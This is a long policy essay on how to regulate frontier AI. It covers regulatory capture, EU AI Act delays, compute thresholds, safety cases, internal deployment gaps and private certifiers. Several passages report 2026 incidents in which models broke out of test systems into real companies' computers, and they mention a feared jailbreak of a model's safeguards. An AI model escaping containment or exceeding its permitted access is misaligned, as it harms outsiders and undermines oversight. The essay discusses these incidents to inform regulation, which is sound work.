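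In its 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a House committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software, a delay he considered catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

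Delegation was only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a solution.

AI auditing shares the features that did the most damage. The developer pays the evaluator, knows far more than the government, and loses sales to a rival when an inspection takes longer. The developer can also change a model after the evaluator has examined it, much as Boeing changed MCAS.

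An AI evaluator would at least work for a separate company, so the developer couldn't fire or demote the person who found a problem. But with only about five frontier developers, an evaluator that offends one of them could lose a fifth of its market. The FAA also had detailed technical standards and didn't need to go to court to refuse to certify a plane. The Commerce Department would have neither advantage under Anthropic's draft. And when two new planes crash within five months, the problem is obvious, while the victims of an AI model may not know what harmed them.

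Congress responded in late 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and by banning manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work. Lawmakers could include both protections in an AI law from the start.

### When officials reward and punish

Anthropic had reason to fear a government that could halt its models. The administration was already hostile to Anthropic when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led the company to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026. The two had fought over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed his disdain for the company, as Axios notes.

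There was also a plausible safety reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites reports that officials feared a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, might let people use Fable's hacking abilities. Officials said they had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The warning about the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon. Amazon builds competing models, so its motives are not entirely clear either, but it has also invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose money from a withdrawal.

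Transformer said it was hard to tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company they disliked. The safety explanation became somewhat more likely when the administration soon asked OpenAI to limit a release too, and let Anthropic's models return within three weeks. A government trying to destroy Anthropic would probably have kept them off the market for longer. But the administration published no tests or thresholds, so outsiders can't rule out that it treated Anthropic more harshly than it would have treated a company it liked.

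Officials can benefit from this power without blocking anything. In September 1972, President Nixon predicted on tape that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have "damnable, damnable problems" because it owned television stations with licenses to renew. Several groups, some with ties to Nixon, then challenged the licenses of its Florida stations. The *Post* kept its licenses, but only after an expensive fight. An AI developer whose models need government approval might decide not to criticize the president, to avoid a similar fight.

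A company might also give a politician money. The economist Fred McChesney argued in the 1980s that politicians can raise funds by threatening an industry with rules and then not imposing them. The Campaign Legal Center describes AI companies joining other donors in rushing to fund Trump's second inauguration. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is donating to win favors or to protect itself from threatened rules.

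Political misuse can also weaken the rules. Hashim thinks Anthropic clearly wrote its draft to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. If he is right, a developer that had asked for regulation responded to one arbitrary use of power in June by proposing to make dangerous models harder to stop.

### How to tell whether a rule is captured

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars have often alleged regulatory capture on thin evidence. They ask anyone who alleges it to show what the public interest required, that the policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. A company's support for a rule does not meet this standard by itself.

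Anthropic's October draft doesn't pass this test, because no policy has changed. The draft is evidence of what the company wanted. Public criticism made Anthropic promise a rewrite, which suggests that other people can resist.

California's SB 53 is a better candidate for capture, because legislators cut its maximum fine and narrowed its reporting duties before passing it. The public would arguably have been better off with the original fine. But proving capture would require showing that companies asked for the lower fine and that legislators agreed because of them, rather than, for example, to avoid a veto from a governor with his own doubts.

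The test can be too demanding when the evidence is private. A lobbyist who persuades a senator over dinner leaves no record, and a company can gain from an official's ignorance without doing anything. Still, the three questions help to distinguish a law that a developer shaped for its own benefit from one that it merely liked.

### Protecting the regulator

An agency that blocks or clears a model could publish its test results and explain its decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Developers could then check whether the agency had treated a rival's model the same way, and the public could see when it ignored its own experts. Anthropic's framework recommends holding all equally capable models to the same standards and keeping unrelated grievances out of the decision.

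**Outside funding.** Unusually good evidence shows that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some of the factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

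An AI agency could charge every frontier developer a fee and assign the evaluators itself. Repeating their measurements would be harder than measuring a chimney's emissions a second time, because two honest evaluators might disagree about the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. The agency could still have someone rerun specific tests, which would catch an evaluator who had skipped or misreported them.

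Court review can protect a company from a vindictive official even if the agency acts before a judge rules. The agency could issue an order that takes effect immediately and expires unless a judge upholds it within, say, ten days. Wrongly halting a model for ten days would sacrifice only a third as much benefit as the 30-day review in the earlier example. Anthropic's framework includes such temporary orders as an option, and Mowshowitz wants something similar, so the October draft missed a possible compromise.

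State insurance regulators pay for some consumer representatives to take part in their meetings. Daniel Schwarcz, writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, thinks such programs can help limit regulatory capture. An AI law could likewise provide funding for a few independent experts to argue on behalf of people who don't build or buy frontier models, and give those experts access to the same evidence as the developers' lawyers.

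### When a captured rule is still worth having

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which companies have reduced the benefits of a rule that still does some good. Much of the argument over Anthropic's draft is about whether it would be strong or weak capture.

Suppose a well-designed federal law would cost $100 million a year and prevent $400 million of expected harm, for a net benefit of $300 million. Lobbyists weaken it until it prevents only $200 million of harm at the same cost. The public loses $200 million a year in benefits, but the law still has a net benefit of $100 million a year, so repealing it would be a mistake.

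But if the weakened law preempts state laws that provide a net benefit of $150 million a year, the public ends up $50 million a year worse off than if Congress had done nothing. A three-year limit on preemption, like the one in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, would cap that loss at $150 million, plus the value of any better laws the states would have passed in the meantime. A federal law that left stronger state rules in force would avoid this loss.

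A weak law can also grow into a stronger one. The American drug law that Frances Kelsey used to delay thalidomide's approval was weak, but Congress later strengthened it. Hashim fears that Anthropic's bill would instead prevent stronger regulation later. His fear seems justified for the October text, because it would have kept both the states and the Commerce Department from raising the standard.

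## Whether regulation is too slow or aims at the wrong things

A law can arrive too late or guard against the wrong danger even if no company has captured it. Friedman describes a "pacing problem": by the time officials understand a model and take a rule through the required steps, developers may have moved on to something the rule's writers did not expect.

### Seven years in Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so the European Union has the longest record to judge. The table uses dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

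| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposed the law | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agreed on it | 32 |
| August 2024 | It entered into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties began for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission could enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 79 |
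| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | 87 |

Eighty-seven months would be long enough for about 17 steps like OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2.

The comparison is a little unfair for frontier AI, though. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and they took effect on schedule. The delayed duties apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, policing and medicine. If the EU had passed the original text within a year, the law would have had no rules for frontier developers.

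Those duties were postponed because the detailed rules were unfinished. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026. Forkast reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their enforcement authorities by June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the postponement to delays in finishing standards and designating authorities. It gave stand-alone systems another 16 months and systems inside products another 12.

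The EU can legislate in eight months when the change is narrow and governments want it. The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Negotiators also used it to ban AI apps that make fake sexual images of real people, and that ban began to apply on December 2. Turning a broad requirement into instructions that an engineer can follow takes much longer. Europe's standards bodies had almost two years and still weren't ready, which makes the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay look less excessive.

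Enforcement took another year to begin. Frontier developers had duties from August 2025, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office could engage with them only informally until August 2026. Anthropic's intrusion in January 2026 and Google's in May both happened during that year.

The AI Office was quick to use its power to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the power took effect. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' intrusions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both companies had already handed over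 documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. But requesting information is much easier than proving a violation. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counted 145 staff at the AI Office, with 34 in compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission wants 38 more, but hiring them depends on the 2027 budget. The staff shortage is probably the easiest cause of delay in Europe to fix.

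### Faster rules in the United States

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the long process an American agency would face in issuing rules under a new AI law. The White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, the agency has to respond, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final text. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting research and drafting. Getting permission to send a standard questionnaire to the industry can take more than 200 days, and the agency would need new permission whenever it changed the questions.

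Real agencies are often even slower. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 58 workplace safety standards in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to write one, and the fastest took 15 months.

Congress can exempt an AI agency from most of these steps. An agency can also skip public comment if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a survey finding that about a third of federal rules came out without advance notice. Courts read the good cause exception narrowly, though they allowed it for a 2003 rule that let officials revoke pilots' licenses on security grounds. A judge struck down the pandemic mask mandate on planes and trains partly because health officials had misused the exception.

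Emergency powers are faster still, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. An emergency order can stop a model that officials have reason to fear, but developers can't learn from it how to build a safer one. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it.

Legislators can avoid some of the delay by writing a broad duty that needs no new text for each model, like the duty of care that senators considered in 2026. American employers have had a broad duty since 1970 to protect workers from recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, even where OSHA hasn't written a standard. This gives workers some protection during the seven years that a standard takes, but OSHA can struggle to enforce it. A roofer in Ohio died after collapsing in the heat in 2012,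 and OSHA, which had no heat standard, cited his employer under the broad duty. In 2019 a review commission threw the citation out because officials hadn't proved their case.

Rules can also change on a schedule. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators to review a rule, but if they can't agree on a replacement, the public loses the protection. In Europe in 2026, companies and governments used the chance to revise the AI Act to postpone parts of it, which suggests that reopening a law can also delay it.

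### Thresholds based on computing power

Most frontier laws use a computing threshold to decide which models they cover. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: developers can train dangerous models only on large, monitored clusters of computers, and any model they can train with less computing power is harmless.

The second condition is getting weaker because developers can make a model more capable after training it. Engineers call running a trained model *inference*. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed European, American and British thresholds and found that none of them counts inference. Suppose a model solves a difficult hacking problem on only 2% of attempts, and a program can check whether an attempt worked. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

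1 − 0.98^*n*,

which is about 87% for 100 attempts. A patient attacker therefore has a much more capable tool than the training figure suggests. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason for a long time. That is a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25.

Developers can also start from somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that retraining a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. Another technique, called distillation, is to train a small model on a large one's answers. Training also gets more efficient every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of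 performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about 27 months later.

One proposed repair is to count both kinds of computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a score of the form

*a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute),

where *a* and *b* are weights. The trouble is that customers decide how much inference to use, so the developer doesn't know the second number when it releases the model. If the weights are public, it may never know.

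A capability-based trigger, like the classified hacking test in the June 2026 executive order, tests directly for dangerous capabilities. But officials can't run the test until the developer has trained the model, and a model may pass only because the testers didn't find the right way to use it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest that the law should instead cover companies, such as those that spend heavily on AI research. Such a law would apply to everything a company does, including models it never releases, and wouldn't need updating whenever training methods changed. The July FRONTIER Act partly worked this way, with its thresholds for spending and revenue, but it would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply.

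Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful as a first filter, and this seems right. Before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use, so it can tell from a threshold whether to expect questions. Capability tests can then identify the models that need stricter treatment, including some that the threshold missed.

### Safety on paper

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire after refueling in midair over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The plane had a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% unclassified, but still treated the work as finished.

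Some AI researchers want frontier developers to write safety cases for their models. The idea is sensible, but a developer could easily make the same mistake. Before the 2026 intrusions, developers assumed that Irregular's test systems were offline. A safety case that repeated this assumption would have looked complete, and writing it might have kept a security engineer too busy to check whether the systems really were offline.

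Regulators can reduce this danger by checking developers' claims themselves. The European Commission says the AI Office can request documents, demand access to a model and evaluate it. Officials would learn more from a few unannounced checks than from another hundred pages of the developer's documents, and the checks would give the developer a reason to make those documents accurate. Studies of American factories that had to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals suggest that paperwork can change behavior when it makes people look for problems.

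### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that starts when a developer sells a model doesn't cover what the model does before then. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use versions of their models with fewer safeguards internally, and may let them read private code or start new training runs. Outsiders don't know about this unless the company tells them.

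Kwon and Casper compared four laws and bills and found gaps in all of them. The California and New York laws cover companies' internal use of models, but some duties depend on whether a company uses one "extensively", which neither law defines. Companies summarize their risks quarterly, though an internal model can change daily. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let officials demand a developer's code and data, but its penalties applied only to models released outside the company.

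The Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may settle what the European law covers. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, argues that the Act applies once a company starts using a system, even if only its own staff use it. But the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, and lawyers quoted by Constantin say this means it doesn't cover testing. If they are right, the Act could cover a model when it writes software for its developer but not when the same model breaks into a stranger's computers during a test.

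A developer could hardly rely on the exemption for tests of a model that customers were already using. Kwon and Casper also read the incident-reporting commitments in Europe's voluntary Code as covering a model's whole life, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code. Legislators could close the gap by basing the duty on the danger a model poses instead of on its sale. For example, anyone running a model with strong hacking skills could be required to isolate it and report any escape, whatever their purpose. Research that threatens nobody outside the laboratory could stay exempt.

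### Moving abroad and open-weight models

Strict rules might make developers move. Moving makes it easier to escape rules about training or internal use than rules about selling models, because a company that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to obey European law to sell to Europeans. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that pollution rules had only small effects on where companies put their plants, mostly in the dirtiest and most energy-intensive industries. Frontier developers also need chips, electricity and a few thousand specialists, most of whom would rather not move. But developers can train a model in one country and use it in another, while steelmakers can't split their work between countries as easily.

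Customers can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can relocate. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months.

Suppose a rule cuts the harm from each use of American models by a fraction *r*, but a fraction *s* of all use moves to open models. Each use of those models does *k* times as much harm as an American model did before the rule. Total harm falls only if

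*s* < *r* / (*r* + *k* − 1).

If the rule halves the harm per use, and open models are three times as harmful as the regulated models were before the rule, total harm rises once more than 20% of use moves to open models. A shift that large seems unlikely among ordinary customers, who want the best model and don't notice most safety rules, but it is quite likely among criminals, who have the most reason to switch.

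So a national rule on the best American models mainly delays misuse. A seven-month delay is still worth having if defenders use it well. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and helped defenders fix the flaws the model had found, criminals who later used an open model had fewer flaws to exploit. The objection is much weaker for accidents such as the 2026 intrusions, because an American developer that checks its test systems prevents its own accidents whatever Chinese companies do.

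### How nuclear safety rules may have cost lives

Rules can also do harm by making something useful too expensive, as many people think happened with nuclear power. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that construction costs, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, rose by about 23% a year for American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Many reactors finished after the accident cost much more, and utilities eventually stopped ordering new reactors.

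Utilities that didn't build reactors mostly burned coal and gas, and coal smoke kills people every day in normal use. Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017) gives the most dramatic estimate, that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 if it had kept getting cheaper and spreading as fast as it did before the late 1960s. This is an upper limit, and it assumes an early trend would have lasted almost half a century. But even a tenth of that figure would far exceed mainstream estimates of deaths from all reactor accidents.

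More direct evidence comes from Tennessee. After Three Mile Island, federal inspectors became stricter, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large nuclear plants over safety concerns. *Impacts of Nuclear Plant Shutdown on Coal-Fired Power Generation and Infant Health* (Edson Severnini, 2017) found that coal plants replaced most of the electricity, the air near them got dirtier, and babies born there weighed less. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government kept reactors closed, electricity became more expensive, and people used less heating. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths from the accident.

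#### How much regulation was to blame

Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) found that the real cost of building American nuclear capacity rose 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants, which also had to meet tougher rules. He attributed most of the increase to tighter safety and environmental requirements.

Later work puts more of the blame on the industry. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, found that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers' productivity was as low as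 one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

Even with these findings, regulators still seem partly responsible for the high costs. Supervisors were expensive partly because inspectors wanted records of everything, and when a rule changed halfway through construction, workers had to tear things out and start again. South Korea also regulates nuclear safety, yet Lovering and colleagues found that its construction costs fell over time. Korean companies built similar reactors repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different designs. Safety rules were probably most expensive when they changed often and applied to plants of many different designs.

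Constantly updating AI rules could raise developers' costs. Retraining a model is cheaper than rebuilding a nuclear reactor, but a new requirement in the last month of a long training run could still be very expensive. Regulators could reduce this cost by applying most new rules only to models whose training hasn't started, with exceptions for urgent dangers.

More generally, regulators should count the danger of going without a product. But the comparison with nuclear power favors AI regulation in one respect, because the harm from a short delay doesn't last as long. A reactor not built in 1980 meant more coal smoke until 2020, while a model released a month late makes up most of the lost benefit by the end of the year.

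### Private regulators with a government license

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different answer to slow government in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what result it wants and license several private companies to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these private regulators and follow its rules, but could choose which one and switch later.

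The government might, for example, set a maximum rate at which models enter real companies' systems, to prevent intrusions like those of 2026. One private regulator might require physically disconnected computers, while another might use software that monitors every connection. The government would compare their results and revoke the license of any regulator whose results fell short. If a new kind of model made the old tests useless, a private regulator could replace them within a week. Private regulators could also pay specialists far more than a government salary.

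The plan needs a result that officials can measure, and they can measure intrusions more easily than catastrophes. If a private regulator's clients have never caused a pandemic, officials can't tell from that record whether the regulator is lax or excellent.

#### When inspectors compete

A developer may also prefer the private regulator that finds the fewest problems. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars considerably more often, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Measuring exhaust is much easier than judging whether a frontier model is dangerous.

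In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used a mathematical model to test Hadfield and Clark's idea. They found that paying private regulators only when they catch a developer doing something unsafe works badly, because developers learn to behave well when the regulators are looking hard, and the regulators then have nothing to earn by improving. The researchers recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

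Whether a private regulator inspects thoroughly depends heavily on the size of the penalty for carelessness. Suppose a thorough inspection costs it an extra $5 million, 5% of developers are unsafe, and the government discovers 40% of the cases that a careless inspector misses. If the penalty is losing a $50 million fee, the private regulator expects to lose only $1 million by being careless (5% × 40% × $50 million), so it skips the extra work. If the penalty is forfeiting a $500 million bond, it expects to lose $10 million, so it does the work. The government would still have to inspect some developers itself, because the penalty won't deter carelessness if the government never discovers a private regulator's mistakes.

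### Protection from lawsuits for certified developers

Ball proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them every year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims when a customer misuses its model to hurt somebody. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful.

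The protection covers only some harms to third parties. If a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's bank login, the victim could sue the criminal but usually not the developer. The owner of the hacked database could still sue Anthropic, because no customer had misused the model. Ball explicitly leaves developers liable when their models escape during testing and harm outsiders.

A careful developer already has a good defense against a negligence claim, so a certificate would mostly give it certainty and lower legal bills. Developers that were somewhat but not grossly careless would gain the most, and their victims would bear the losses. Certified developers would also have less reason to take precautions beyond the private body's standards. Ball replies that courts are a poor place to make technical rules for a technology that so many people use in so many ways. He compares AI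 developers to phone companies, which owe nothing to people defrauded over the phone.

Under Ball's plan, the commission could punish a bad certifier by taking away its license, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier that looks likely to lose its license. But the commission might be afraid to use a penalty that would expose half the industry to lawsuits overnight. Prosecutors faced a similar problem in accounting after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Only four large firms were left to audit the world's biggest companies, so prosecutors had a strong reason to avoid destroying another one.

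The protection also makes lenient certifiers more attractive. A developer that hires a lax auditor today can still lose a lawsuit brought by a victim. Under Ball's plan, the lax auditor would offer legal protection from such lawsuits as well as an easy inspection.

California considered a plan of this kind in 2025. An early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the state approve private certifiers and given certified developers a defense against claims for injury and property damage. The bill did not become law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers but don't appear to offer protection from lawsuits in return. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 required no outside certifier, but would have protected developers from many suits over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, as long as the developers published certain information about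 their models.

Some older laws offer companies legal protection in return for safety measures without relying on private certifiers. Since 2002 the Department of Homeland Security has been able to limit the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if they followed a recognized cybersecurity standard. Neither law lets a company shop around for a lenient inspector, but the federal law requires someone who can judge the product, and the Ohio law requires a good standard.

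Ball has suggested ways to narrow the protection. The protection could end when a single incident causes more than $500 million in damage or kills more than a certain number of people. Above that level, a court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise. That would keep most everyday fraud cases out of court, but developers could still be held liable if a customer used their model to cause a disaster.
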